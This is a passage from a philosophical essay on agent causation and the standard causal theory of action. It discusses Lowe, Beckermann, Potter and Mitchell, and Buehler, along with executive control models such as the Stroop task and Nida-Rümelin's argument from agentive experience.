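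The argument gives a good reason to include coordinating systems in explanations of what animals do. But a factory's schedule explains why doors and engines reach the assembly line together, and nobody concludes that the factory's causal role consists in anything more than events. Steward would have to show that an animal's control of its parts is different.

### If all substances are causes

E. J. Lowe accepted that a substance causes something if and only if an event involving it does, but he thought that event causation reduces to causation by substances. On his view, when a stone's hitting a window causes the window to break, the more fundamental fact is that the stone causes the window to break by hitting it. O'Connor has since come to agree that all causes are substances. Steward and John Hyman hold instead that substances and events are both causes and that neither kind of causation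 is more basic.

These views avoid the main weakness of the older theories because they do not make people an exception in nature. Clarke thinks anyone who wants to defend irreducible agent causation would do better to argue for it this way, from the nature of causation in general.

A problem with this view is that being a cause no longer distinguishes agents from anything else. Water causes sugar to dissolve in the same sense in which the woman causes her arm to rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an electron might determine what it does without anything determining it to do so. So neither substance causation nor freedom from prior determination is enough for action, and the encyclopedia suggests that agents may differ because what they do is purposive. But the standard theory was already meant to explain purposes. One could translate that theory into Lowe's terms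 by saying that the man in the hall caused his finger to move by coming to intend to flip the switch. The translation changes the theory's account of what is fundamental, but not its account of which movements count as actions or why.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lowe and O'Connor are among those who hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without a prior intention. If so, this power distinguishes agents from other substances, but the general claim about substances does not show that anyone has it.

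### Timing and reasons

In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934), Broad raised a famous difficulty about time. Suppose the woman was at the meeting for an hour and her arm went up at ten past three. If she was the whole cause, then the cause was also present at three o'clock and at half past. A cause without a date cannot explain why its effect happened at one time and not another.

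It may be too much to demand that agent causation explain the timing of every decision. If radioactive decay is undetermined, nothing explains why an atom decays at one moment after existing unchanged for centuries, but people don't usually conclude that its decay has no causes. A defender of agent causation could say the same about some decisions. But the woman raised her arm at ten past three because the chair had just called for a show of hands, and a theory of action should be able to account for that.

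It is similarly unclear how an agent's reasons help to explain her decision if only she causes it. O'Connor answers that a desire explains the decision if she already had the desire and believed that the act would help to satisfy it, and if the intention she causes in deciding is an intention to act in order to satisfy that desire. The man in the hall wanted both to see and to wake his brother. If he intended to flip the switch in order to see, then that is why he flipped it. This answers Davidson's question about which reason he acted for without making the reason a cause.

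Richard Feldman and Andrei Buckareff object that a person can act on a desire without having an intention about that desire. O'Connor could reply that the intention need only be about what the desire is for. Even so, people often act for many reasons at once, and it is implausible that all of those reasons are part of what they intend.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a comparison with a brush fire. Lightning starts the fire, and dryness after a drought helps explain why. That explanation is true only if the dryness had a causal role, and its truth does not depend on a feature of the resulting fire. On O'Connor's account, however, reasons explain decisions through a feature of the resulting intention, without causing anything. It would be odd if decisions were the only events explained this way.

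Both problems are easier to solve if events help cause the decision. In Clarke's 1993 theory, the agent and events together cause a free action. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to lie. Recognising reasons to tell the truth might cause him to decide to tell it, and recognising reasons to lie might cause him to decide to lie, but neither is certain to. By a law of nature, his reasons will cause a decision only if he causes it too. If he tells the truth, the theory can explain why by citing his reasons, as the standard theory does, and can explain the timing by citing events such as someone asking him a question.

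Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of causation can be combined like this. If they can, events explain everything that Broad and O'Connor's critics wanted explained, and agent causation avoids their objections because it has much less to explain. Leo's only remaining role is to determine which of the open decisions he makes, and that brings back the problem of luck.

### Beckermann's objections

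Ansgar Beckermann (2019) rejects agent causation. In *Active Doings and the Principle of the Causal Closure of the Physical World*, he argues that it is hardly intelligible, that it would have a strangely short reach, and that there is no evidence for it.

He begins with the difference between one event causing another and merely coming before it. When a stone hits a window and the window breaks, many philosophers would say the impact caused the break if a law of nature connects the two events and the window would not have broken otherwise. But what is the difference between the woman's arm rising while she is present and her making it rise? Saying that she caused it in the second case only repeats the claim. Experimenters can test whether one event causes another by producing the first and varying everything else, but no one has proposed a comparable test for whether an agent caused an event.

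O'Connor replies that production is basic in both cases, so it need not consist in anything further. That answers the demand for an analysis but doesn't provide a test. Lowe could say more, since he holds that substances cause things *by* doing something. The stone has its effect by hitting the window, and an experimenter can check whether it hit. But if there is always something the woman did or underwent by which she caused her arm to rise, a supporter of the reductive view will cite that event as the cause.

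The objection about reach goes back to Descartes. He knew that a person whose nerves are cut can no longer move his hand, and concluded that the soul acts on the body only in the brain. Defenders of agent causation generally accept that agents directly cause changes only there. Beckermann asks why. He argues that making a muscle contract should be no harder than making a neuron fire, and that an agent should be able to press the keys of a keyboard without using her fingers.

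This is the weakest of his arguments, because causal powers usually have limits. Acid dissolves only what it touches, but it still dissolves things. Steward also agrees that it is untenable to say the agent starts a chain of nerve impulses. On her view, the animal controls what goes on in it throughout the movement. The objection has some force against anyone who thinks the agent does start the chain, because they have no explanation of why its power stops where it does, whereas chemists can explain why acid has to touch what it dissolves.

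Beckermann's point about evidence is more serious. He assumes that agent causation is incompatible with the causal closure of the physical world, the thesis that any cause of a physical event is itself physical. So there would have to be events in the brain, such as the release of a neurotransmitter, that have no sufficient physical cause, and some reason to think that the agent caused them. Beckermann argues that if someone could tip over a bottle five metres away by thought alone in eight attempts out of ten, and careful experimenters could find no trick, it would be reasonable to say that the person did it. No such evidence has been found for either bottles or neurons.

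Defenders of agent causation can reply that no one has been able to check whether the brain is indeterministic in the places where their theories need it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that current knowledge of the brain gives little evidence either way. Steward adds that physicists have not discovered that the physical level fixes everything else. She regards that as a metaphysical claim, and finds it preposterous that the laws of physics dictate stock market crashes. These replies show that science has not refuted agent causation, but its defenders still need a reason to believe in an additional kind of cause. If brain research does not supply one, they must rely on philosophical argument or on the experience of acting.

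### Potter and Mitchell's naturalised agent

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) draw on biology to ask what a physical system would have to be like for the whole system to cause what it does. They propose eight criteria, which a system can meet to varying degrees. Each criterion helps answer a challenge to the idea that the agent is a cause.

| Threat to the agent as a cause | Criteria meant to meet it |
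|---|---|
| The environment determines what the system does | A boundary that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings; persistence through time; activity that starts from within |
| Some part of the system determines what it does | Integration of the parts into a whole |
| The smallest physical components determine what it does | Indeterminacy at the lowest level; higher-level patterns that many lower-level ones can realise; a history that gives these patterns meaning |
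| Mental states determine what it does, leaving the agent out | Goals and values that belong to the whole system |

Biologists have traced a pathway from a receptor in a bacterium's membrane to the flagellum that drives it toward food. This pathway alone does not explain why the bacterium swims. The bacterium's metabolic state alters how the pathway works, so the same chemical does not always have the same effect. The bacterium swims toward food because doing so helped its ancestors survive. In this sense the food means something good to the bacterium, which survives or dies as a whole.

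The criterion of many realisations relies on the same reasoning as List and Menzies's argument about the monkey. The criterion of indeterminacy is less secure. Potter and Mitchell treat it as established that a system's complete physical state does not determine its next state, but some interpretations of quantum theory are deterministic, and physicists have not agreed on which interpretation is right. Even if they are right, indeterminacy may not help. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply to a related paper by Potter and Mitchell on free will, points out that on their own view, a system must constrain the indeterminacy among its parts before it can have control.

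The last threat in the table is the standard theory. Potter and Mitchell reply that only an agent can have beliefs, desires and intentions. A neuron can't want anything, and an intention can't cause anything unless someone has it. They contend that when all of an agent's psychological states work together as an integrated whole, with the meaning that their history has given them, this "just is agent causation".

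This does not seem irreducible in Chisholm's sense. If the woman raising her arm is nothing more than her integrated psychological states causing it to rise, then her agency consists in causation by states, as it does on the reductive view. An intention does need someone to have it, but Davidson's followers never doubted that. When they cite the man's wanting the hall lit, they mean a state of the man. Potter and Mitchell give good reasons not to credit an action to one brain region or to the particles in the body, but Chisholm was not opposing either of those views.

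Potter and Mitchell nonetheless help the reductive view. Wallace complained that its supporters say little about why the person who contains the causal processes counts as the one who acts. Potter and Mitchell can answer that evolution and learning have shaped these processes to serve the whole organism. They do not claim that only living things could meet their criteria.

### Active doings without agent causation

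Beckermann agrees that there is a real difference between what animals do and what happens to them, and he tries to explain it without agent causation. He begins with the forces that move an animal. When a dog's owner drags it away from a tree by the leash, an external force moves the dog. When the dog hears a key in the lock and runs to the door, the noise is a cause of its running, but its own muscles supply the energy.

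That is not enough, because in the knee-jerk reflex the energy also comes from within. A doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, a signal travels to the spinal cord and back, and the leg kicks without involving the brain. So Beckermann adds that the impulse must come from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands for movement. This is still not enough. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated nearby areas of patients' brains during surgery and produced complete movements of their limbs. The patients felt that someone had imposed the movements on them.

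Beckermann suggests that whether a movement is an animal's own doing depends on its history inside the brain. People and many animals are autonomous systems, meaning that they can assess a situation and choose, from a range of possible behaviours, the one that serves their goals. A dog under attack, for instance, must choose whether to fight or run. A movement is the animal's own doing when the animal's central control system governs the impulses in the motor cortex that produce it, provided that nobody is manipulating that system from outside. Every step in this process could be a physical event with physical causes.

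The account handles the knee-jerk and Penfield's patients well, but the motor cortex cannot be essential to doing something, since an insect has none and still seems to act. The account must therefore depend mainly on the control system. Beckermann also says that the dog itself plays no role in causing its behaviour, which is what the disappearing agent argument would lead one to expect of him. He did not need to say this, because he could hold that the dog's causing its running consists in its control system producing the running in the right way.

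It is also unclear what "governs" means here. Processes in the climber's own brain loosened his grip, and nobody was manipulating him, so Beckermann's view has the same problem of causal deviance as the standard theory.

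## Executive control as a mechanism and as the agent's intervention

Beckermann does not explain how a control system governs a movement. Psychologists study this question as executive control, the capacity to direct attention, thought and movement toward a goal despite habit or distraction. Supporters of the reductive view expect a mechanism in the brain to explain this capacity. Some of their opponents think the agent itself intervenes by exercising it.

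The usual example is a task that the American psychologist J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935. A person sees the word RED printed in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The right answer is "green", but reading is such a strong habit that "red" comes to mind as well. Stroop's participants managed the task, but they took about 110 seconds to name the ink colours of a hundred such words, compared with about 63 seconds to name the colours of a hundred coloured squares.

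### How a mechanism could name the ink

In 1990 Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland built a neural network that performs the Stroop task. One pathway runs from the ink colour to the spoken answer, and another from the word to the answer. The word pathway is stronger because it was trained more. A separate unit represents the goal of naming colours and, when active, adds input to the colour pathway.

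A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a pathway's activity is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is its total input. This function is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat when x is very low and steepest when x is zero. At rest, x is −4 in both pathways. The green ink adds 2 to the colour pathway, the word RED adds 3 to the word pathway, and the goal, when active, adds 4 to the colour pathway.

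| What the person sees | Change in activity without the goal | Change in activity with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Green ink | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The word RED | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the goal, the word has the larger effect and the network answers "red". With the goal, the colour pathway starts from the steep part of the curve, so the same ink has almost four times the effect and the network answers "green". The word still slows the answer because its effect is as large as before. No part of the network considers the two answers and picks one.

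Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2001 that patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represent goals and send "bias signals" to other brain structures. The philosopher Denis Buehler quotes their description in *Agential capacities* (2022).

Donald Norman and Tim Shallice had already proposed a similar model for action in general, published in 1986. In their model, routine activities such as pouring tea have stored programs, called schemas. Things in the surroundings trigger schemas, the schemas compete, and the strongest one runs. A supervisory system can strengthen or weaken a schema when the task is new or dangerous, or when the person has to resist a habit. It affects movement only by biasing this competition.

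Neither model explains how the amount of control changes. In 2001 Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues proposed that a region called the anterior cingulate cortex registers conflict between responses. For two competing responses, conflict is proportional to the product of their activities. If "red" and "green" are both at 0.5, the product is 0.25, and if they are at 0.1 and 0.9, it is only 0.09. Conflict on one trial then raises control on the next:

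C(next) = λC + (1 − λ)(αE + β)

Here C is the strength of control, E is the conflict, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the earlier level of control carries over. The constant α sets how strongly control responds to conflict, and β sets its level when there is no conflict. The equation predicts that a mismatched word will interfere less if the word before it was also mismatched, which is what experimenters find. Ulrich Mayr and his colleagues objected in 2003 that repeated stimuli could produce the same pattern without any monitoring, but later experiments that avoided repetitions still found an effect.

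The list of executive functions is less settled than these models suggest. *On Action and Integration* (2025), a philosophical paper, still uses the list from a 2013 review by the neuroscientist Adele Diamond: working memory, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. The paper takes no position on how hierarchical the control system is. Inhibition is the most doubtful item. Alodie Rey-Mermet and her colleagues reported in 2018 that different tests of inhibition correlate only weakly, so they may not all measure a single ability.

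### The homunculus problem

If Norman and Shallice's supervisory system understood the instructions, looked at the ink and the word, and decided what to say, it would be a homunculus, a little person inside the head with every ability the theory was supposed to explain. We would then have to explain how the supervisor controls itself. Daniel Dennett answers that inner controllers are harmless if each can do less than the whole person and the simplest ones do nothing that a machine could not do. Botvinick's conflict monitor meets both conditions, since it only multiplies two numbers.

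The 1990 network passes this test less clearly, because the modellers themselves switched on the unit for the goal. Later models need less of this help. In 2005 Nicolas Rougier and his colleagues trained a network that developed its own representations of rules and kept them active while they were useful. *Explicating agency*, also by Buehler, describes work by Etienne Koechlin's group on how people switch between tasks. One set of brain regions tracks how reliable the current approach is, another tracks the reliability of several alternatives, and the interaction between them determines when to switch.

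In *Banishing the Control Homunculi* (2014), Frederick Verbruggen, Ian McLaren and Christopher Chambers criticized theories that rely on a homunculus to explain control. They complained that many theories assign jobs such as "response inhibition" or "updating" to parts of an executive system without explaining how those parts do them. They proposed starting with three simpler processes: detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. Other processes adjust these three over different periods. For example, someone doing the Stroop task prepares by keeping the rule in memory, and slows down after a mistake.

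Control can even become a habit with practice. Verbruggen and Gordon Logan found that people who repeatedly withheld a response to a particular stimulus were later slower to respond to it, even when they were supposed to respond. A learned association therefore helped produce stopping, which seems a clear case of executive control.

Buehler thinks the charge that executive control explains nothing may have been fair thirty years ago but no longer is, because psychologists can now describe each executive function independently and test predictions about it. His reply is convincing for functions such as holding a colour in memory. It is less convincing when he writes that "a mechanism determines" which information is relevant to a task, since judging relevance is much of what a controller was supposed to do. He calls the current account a partial sketch of a mechanism, which seems right. But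 its gaps don't make it circular, and researchers have been explaining the missing parts in terms of simpler processes.

### Schroeter's conscious self

François Schroeter argued in *Endorsement and Autonomous Agency* (2004) that the standard causal theory cannot account for executive control, even with Velleman's additions. He assigned this control to the conscious self. Suppose a woman has decided to exercise this evening. According to Schroeter, when the time comes, her conscious self can issue a command such as "Start going to the gym right now!", which directly activates her motor system. She also has a plan and is aware in advance of how it will unfold, so her actions remain under her control.

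It is unclear what issuing a command consists in. If it is something she does, it needs explaining as much as walking to the gym does, and explaining it by a further command would start a regress. If it is a conscious event that activates the motor system, a supporter of the standard theory can accept it as one more mental cause. If the self is the whole woman and her commanding does not consist in events, the proposal seems to be a form of agent causation, though Schroeter denied this. If the self is only a part of her, it is a homunculus.

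Schroeter may also have given consciousness too large a role. A person doing the Stroop task is aware of her goal, but not of how it leads her to name the ink colour instead of reading the word, and *On Action and Integration* notes that many executive processes are unconscious. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, defends the importance of conscious control against arguments of this kind, and Bayne argues that volition is essentially conscious. Even if both are right, it doesn't follow that the self Schroeter describes exists, because the conscious states might themselves control the action.

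### Brent's exertion of effort

Brent (2017), in *Agent causation as a solution to the problem of action*, defends the agent's role without relying on consciousness. His first argument relies on the exclusion assumption. If only events are causes, and a man's mental events cause his movement, then the man causes it only if he is identical with those events. Brent argues that he is not, because he is a living human body. Clarke's wrecking ball example is an objection to this argument too, since the ball causes damage even though it is not identical with its striking the wall.

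Brent's positive proposal is more original. In his example, a man lifts a heavy box and holds it up. The man starts the movement against gravity by exerting effort, keeps the box up by continuing to exert effort as his muscles tire, and controls how the box moves by exerting more or less. Brent grants that wanting to hold the box up may help motivate the man, but says that the exertion is what keeps it there.

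This exertion is the man's exercise of a causal power, which works together with the powers of his limbs, much as two billiard balls change each other's motion when they collide. It is neither a mental event of trying nor a separate action he performs to lift the box. In mental actions the effort is mental, so the same account could apply to someone ignoring the word RED. Brent is not defending free will, and he allows that earlier events might determine that the man exerts effort.

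The theory deals well with the climber whose nerves loosened his grip. His hands opened without any exertion, so he did not let go. Because exertion and movement occur together, nothing can intervene between them. Earlier events can cause the exertion, though, so nerves could still intervene before it. If the climber's intention made him panic and fling the rope away, Brent could reasonably say that he acted, though not in the way he intended.

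It is harder to say what makes an exertion the agent's. When a sleeping man has a cramp, his calf muscle strains as hard as it would in a race, but he is not exerting himself. Brent can exclude the cramp by saying that the man's muscle is contracting but the man is not doing anything, but then "exerting effort" already means something an agent does, which is what needed explaining. Brent's framework of powers does not help either, because he says a person causes things in the same sense as any physical object does. A physiologist would describe the man holding the box in terms of signals to his muscles that grow stronger as the muscles tire. Brent gives no reason to think the man's exertion is anything more than these signals and their effects.

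### Buehler's middle position

Buehler thinks both traditions are incomplete. Causal theorists describe feedback mechanisms that compare a movement with an intention and correct it, but they have not said which of the body's many feedback mechanisms amount to guidance by the person. Their opponents say the person has a basic capacity to act, but do not explain how exercising it brings about all the processes in her eyes, memory and muscles.

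He calls this the problem of guidance, which is to explain how a person's activities are flexibly coordinated toward a goal and, as Frankfurt asked, what makes the guidance hers. He answers that people have a primitive capacity to guide their activities, and that the executive system "actually constitutes" this capacity. The capacity is primitive in that a person does not guide an activity by performing another act of coordination.

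Buehler argues for this only in the case of visual attention, although he believes it holds more widely. His example is a birdwatcher searching the trees for a robin. According to the psychologists he relies on, her visual system contains a priority map, which gives every place in the scene a value, and her attention moves to the place with the highest value. Two systems affect the map. One responds within about 120 milliseconds to things that stand out, such as a flash. The other responds to goals and expectations, among other things, and takes about 300 milliseconds.

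It would be natural to identify her guidance with the second system, but Buehler shows that this is wrong. If the robin happens to be the only red thing in a bush, the first system helps her find it. The second system can also get in her way. People who have repeatedly searched for green diamonds keep looking at green diamonds after their goal has changed to red circles. So something must regulate both systems according to her current goal, and the executive system does this through four functions:

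- switching sets up the memories and abilities that a task needs;
- maintenance keeps the goal active in working memory;
- resource allocation strengthens the processes that help;
- inhibition weakens distractions and unwanted habits.

An experiment by Christian Olivers and Martin Eimer illustrates resource allocation. They asked people to remember a colour for a later test and meanwhile to search for a tilted line. A distractor in the remembered colour slowed the search by about 30 milliseconds when people knew which task was coming next, and by about 65 when they did not. Buehler infers that the executive system can favour the memory needed for the next task when people know which task that is.

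Such results show that executive control accompanies guidance. To show that it constitutes guidance, Buehler uses a test from the philosophy of neuroscience called mutual manipulability. A part of a system is a component of a capacity if changing how the capacity is exercised changes what the part does, and vice versa. When people begin a guided search, their brain waves show the signature of working memory. When experimenters load working memory with other material, the search slows and distractors attract more attention.

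The test by itself is too easy to pass. Blood flow to parts of the brain would pass it, since searching changes that flow and cutting it off would change the search. Buehler considers a similar case, damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision. He answers that such damage is too unspecific, because it affects passive shifts of attention as well as guided ones. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on his earlier evidence that executive control is present in guided shifts and absent from passive ones.

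Buehler then explains why the guidance belongs to the person. What a whole person does is usually connected with her beliefs, desires and intentions, and usually coordinates most of her parts. When the birdwatcher walks, her posture adjusts to her steps, but nothing like this happens when her knee jerks. Buehler says that the executive system is the only known psychological structure that coordinates so many of a person's parts in light of her own goals. Wallace asks why the person who contains these processes counts as the one who acts, and this is a better answer than causal theorists have usually given.

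### Constitution and reduction

Buehler claims that in actual people the executive functions are components of the capacity for guidance, and that their working together explains how people guide their attention. He does not define guidance or give necessary or sufficient conditions for it, even given the actual laws of nature. An animal without an executive system might guide what it does in some other way. He leaves open whether agency can be reduced, and adds that there may be causal laws about individuals that the natural sciences have not discovered.

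This is much closer to the claim that acting itself consists in events and states than to a reduction of the concept of action. Buehler says that the causal interactions of at least some of the components constitute exercises of the capacity. If so, the birdwatcher's guiding of her attention consists in certain states and processes affecting others, which is what the reductive view claims about this case. Someone could hold that these interactions are only part of her guidance, but would then have to say what the rest is and what difference it makes to the search. Separate laws about individuals would not be enough, since they might be laws about an individual's states, such as the monkey's intention to reach left.

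So a supporter of the non-reductive view can accept Buehler's account only by adding something to it. The obvious addition is agent causation, but Buehler objects in an earlier paper, *Guidance of Visual Attention*, that agent-causal theories merely stipulate that the individual causes her actions and do not explain under what conditions she guides them.

### Which mental changes are the agent's

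*On Action and Integration* uses the executive system for a different purpose. It starts from John Hyman's view that an action is any causing of a change by a substance, so even acid acts. This view has to explain why some changes belong to the whole person and others, such as the production of blood cells, only to her parts. Hyman answers that a person's actions result from the integrated working of her motor and cognitive systems.

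Requiring the motor system to be involved excludes too much, because a paralysed man can do a sum in his head, and nobody has shown that all such thinking depends on the motor system. Dropping that requirement includes too much, because the cognitive system also does things that the person does not do. It combines colour and shape into the perception of a single object, and it helps to produce a person's distress at an insult, which is something she undergoes. The paper therefore proposes that an action belongs to the whole person when it results from the executive system integrating the work of other systems. This condition covers doing a sum but not combining colour with shape.

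The phrase "results from" causes a familiar problem. People's pupils widen during hard mental work, including the Stroop task. The widening results from the executive system's activity, but nobody would say that people widen their pupils. One could require that the executive system coordinate the change in pursuit of a goal, not just produce it as a side effect. That would exclude the pupils and the climber's loosened grip. But it still requires that the change come about in the right way, which now depends on what counts as executive coordination.

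The paper also tries to account for actions that nobody intends, such as ducking a blow or jumping for joy. Its example of ducking is from a boxing match, where the fighter is already watching his opponent. Ducking an unexpected snowball is harder to explain, because the person isn't prepared for it. Emotional expression is harder still, since some patients with brain damage cannot smile when a doctor asks them to but smile normally at a joke. If a spontaneous smile is something a person does, as Hyman thinks, it seems to need much less executive control than the paper supposes.

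### Habit, mind-wandering and utilisation behaviour

Habits are a test for every view that connects action with control. In *Proactive control and agency*, Baston (2022) describes a driver who means to buy petrol on her way home. She might keep this goal in mind throughout the drive, which psychologists call proactive control. Or she might notice the conflict only as she passes the petrol station and then override her plan to drive straight home, which is reactive control. If she does neither and arrives home without buying petrol, she has made a mistake, but driving home was still something she did.

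The conscious self in Schroeter's account gave no command to pass the petrol station. Schroeter could reply that the driver was aware of the road and could have intervened at any time. Frankfurt made a similar point about a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The car is under his guidance although he does nothing to it. Brent can say that the driver who passed the petrol station exerted effort on the wheel and pedals. *On Action and Integration* answers that habitual actions combine automatic and executive processes. This is plausible for a drive through traffic, but less so for scratching an itch.

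Mind-wandering seems to be the opposite case. When a woman's eyes move along the lines of a book while her thoughts drift to a holiday, she neither commands the drifting nor makes an effort, so Schroeter and Brent can both call it a happening. Whether it counts as one on an executive theory depends partly on a dispute in psychology. Jennifer McVay and Michael Kane argued in 2010 that the mind wanders when executive control fails. Jonathan Smallwood and Jonathan Schooler had argued in 2006 that mind-wandering uses the same executive resources as the task it interrupts. If Smallwood and Schooler are right, executive activity does not show that a person is guiding her thoughts. A defender of the executive theory could answer that thoughts of a holiday can occupy working memory without any goal directing them.

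Buehler contrasts a chess player who works systematically through possible moves with one whose solution "pops" into her mind. The first guides her reasoning and the second does not. Brent would presumably agree, since an unbidden idea takes no effort. This seems right about the moment the idea arrives, but the second player may have set herself the problem and kept her attention on it for ten minutes. Galen Strawson has argued that most mental action is preparation of this kind, and that the thoughts themselves simply come. If so, a person can deserve credit for her solution even though having the idea was something that happened to her. *On Action and Integration* could trace the solution to executive processes that kept the problem in mind, but it would then need to say how directly an idea must result from them to count as the player's doing.

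The most difficult case comes from neurology. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who picked up and used whatever objects he put in front of them. A patient already wearing spectacles would put on a second pair over the first. Lhermitte called this utilisation behaviour. Some patients may have thought he wanted them to use the objects, but in 1989 Shallice and his colleagues reported a patient who used objects in this way while he was supposed to be doing something else.

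Norman and Shallice's model explains this well. The sight of the spectacles triggers the schema for putting them on, and the damaged supervisory system does not suppress it. But the patient reaches accurately, opens the spectacles and fits them over his ears, which is nothing like a spasm, and it is natural to say that he puts them on. This description also fits Brent's theory, because the patient exerts effort.

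If that is right, a movement can be something a person does even without the executive control that would normally have prevented it. This is compatible with Buehler's view, since he never claims that all agency requires executive control. It is more awkward for *On Action and Integration*, which uses executive control to separate what a person does from what only her parts do. The paper says that actions in pathological states need judging case by case, and the patient may well have enough executive control left to coordinate his hands. But he has lost the ability to refrain from doing what the objects prompt him to do. Steward would call this ability half of a two-way power, and in Norman and Shallice's model it depends on a mechanism that an injury can damage while leaving skilled movement intact.

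## The experience of bringing about one's own actions

Many defenders of the non-reductive view rely at least partly on what it is like to act. When the woman at the meeting raises her arm to vote, it seems to her that she raises it, not that a desire and a belief raise it while she looks on. In *The Phenomenology of Agency*, Bayne (2008) calls the conscious states that go with a person's own agency "agentive experiences". If these experiences are accurate, and they present the agent's contribution as more than the effects of her mental states, the reductive view is false.

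### Making a fist

When a man deliberately raises his right hand and closes it into a fist, he ordinarily experiences himself as the source of the movement. In 2003 Terry Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham tried to point to this agentive experience by describing what it is not like. The man might instead have wished for the hand to rise and close, and then found it moving just as he wished. He might also have noticed the wish causing the movement, as people see one billiard ball set another rolling. Horgan repeats the comparison in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology* and says that both of these experiences would be strange.

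Horgan thinks that people usually also experience themselves as acting on purpose, even in routine acts such as finding the right key and turning it in an office door, and as free to do otherwise. Someone who hands his wallet to a gunman still feels that he could refuse, although he knows that refusing would be crazy. Deery reports in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?* that many philosophers agree that people experience this freedom.

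The comparison points to something real, but it damages the standard causal theory less than it seems to. The theory's proponents don't think that people watch their own intentions cause their actions. The man who notices his wish moving his hand is watching the movement, and that may be enough to make his experience alien, whether or not mental states also cause ordinary movements.

### Genuinely active animals

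In *Freedom and the Phenomenology of Agency* (2017), the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin builds an argument on the experience of bringing about one's own actions. She thinks this experience is present in far more than deliberate action. People experience themselves as active when they swing their legs while listening to a talk, dance without planning their steps, or react to a sudden danger on the road, but not when a thought pops into their heads.

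She also thinks that people perceive others as active. When a friend smiles, the smile looks like something the friend does. When a squirrel runs up a tree, the squirrel seems to contribute to its own running.

Her argument concerns causal determination. Earlier events causally determine a movement if, given those events, it had to occur. The movement is microphysically determined if the earlier events are among the smallest physical components of things. The argument can be set out as follows:

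1. People experience their own behaviour, and that of other animals, as something the person or animal brings about in a way that excludes causal determination by earlier events.
2. To be active is to behave in whatever way makes these experiences veridical.
3. Most of these experiences are veridical, unless science gives compelling reasons to think otherwise, and it does not.

Nida-Rümelin concludes that conscious animals are active in most of the behaviour that looks or feels active, and that no such behaviour is microphysically determined. She calls this the view that conscious animals are "genuinely active". She admits that she has only sketched the argument, and that opponents could dispute her description of the experience, appeal to science, or deny that an illusion would be so hard to accept.

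She accepts that people may well see the squirrel run because they have frightened it, but in her opinion they do not see the fear mechanically causing the movement. They see a conscious individual, and seeing it that way rules out its being a "biological robot", a collection of cells whose behaviour is microphysically determined. The same condition would rule out any deterministic machine.

In *Doings and Subject Causation* (2007), Nida-Rümelin made a stronger claim, that people experience themselves as "a cause" of what happens when they act. She accepted that her theory required a weak form of dualism between the subject and the body. Ten years later she called the claim about causes "too quick", and she now says only that people experience themselves as bringing their behaviour about. They might bring it about by being causes, as agent-causal theories hold, or in some other way.

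The weaker claim lets her avoid Broad's objection that a persisting thing has no date and so cannot explain when its effect occurs. She can say that a woman is active in raising her arm while the arm is rising. Her earlier theory also held that the agent is active throughout a movement and does not just start it, which fits how acting feels. But she no longer has a positive account of what it is to bring something about. She adds to the ordinary phrase only the claim that earlier events do not determine the behaviour, which is the part that supporters of the reductive view have most reason to question.

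### The man on the river beach

According to Nida-Rümelin, people can be active on this view even when they could not have done something else. She imagines Anton, who is sitting by a river when a two-year-old boy stumbles into the water. The boy's parents are talking with friends and nobody else is near. Anton sees at once what has happened, runs to the water and pulls the boy out.

Anton is a normal, decent person and he understands the danger. Given this, Nida-Rümelin thinks it is impossible that he would not try to save the boy. She calls an action psychologically determined if the person would do it in every possible situation with the same relevant circumstances and psychology. She sets aside interference, such as a stone falling on Anton's head. How many steps Anton takes and which of the boy's arms he grabs may remain open.

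According to Nida-Rümelin, Anton is nonetheless active, acts freely and deserves praise. She distinguishes between an action being possible *for* Anton and it being possible *that* he does it. It is possible for him to stay seated, because he has the power to do so and does not lose it when he sees the boy fall. But it is not possible that he stays seated, because nothing about staying seated attracts him. If his movements were microphysically determined, however, he would not be active at all.

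This is a good argument against libertarians who think that a free agent must be able to decide differently with exactly the same beliefs and values. They would have to say that nobody ever freely chooses an option that is clearly the best. But psychological and causal determination may not be as different as she needs them to be. By List and Menzies's test, Anton's seeing the boy fall is a cause of his rescue attempt, because he tries to save the boy if he sees the fall and stays where he is if he doesn't. His psychology even guarantees the attempt when he sees the fall.

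Nida-Rümelin insists that no mental event causes Anton's limbs to move, so she must reject this account of causes. She could add that his psychology fixes only the kind of thing he does, not his particular movements. But that leaves only details undetermined, such as which arm he grabs. It would be odd if Anton's being active depended on whether earlier events had fixed those details too.

Nida-Rümelin treats other choices as libertarians do. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis force a mother to decide which of her two children will live. Nida-Rümelin thinks that such a decision could be arbitrary, so that the mother might have chosen the other child with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. The same could be true of someone who likes ginger and lemon ice cream equally and asks for ginger. She thinks her view gains strong support from accommodating both Anton and these cases, provided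 that no rival can do the same. But the standard theory does not require causes to determine their effects, so its supporters can say that Anton's reasons made his attempt certain, while the reasons for ginger and for lemon left either choice open.

### Whether experience excludes earlier causes

Clarke makes the simplest objection to her description of the experience. Even if people do not experience their actions as caused by mental states, it does not follow that they experience them as *not* caused by mental states. Similarly, a person who touches a warm stove does not feel moving molecules, but the feeling is compatible with them, so physicists could discover that heat consists in molecular motion without showing that the feeling is an illusion.

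Clarke thinks that agentive experience is neutral in this way. To conflict with the standard theory, it would have to present the agent as a cause whose causing does not consist in causation by events. Few people have this sophisticated idea, and Clarke finds it incredible that the experience of people who lack it could include it. He allows that some philosophers might experience their actions like this because of what they believe, as an expert forester might see a pine where others just see a tree. If the standard theory is true, any such philosophers are under an illusion, but most people are not.

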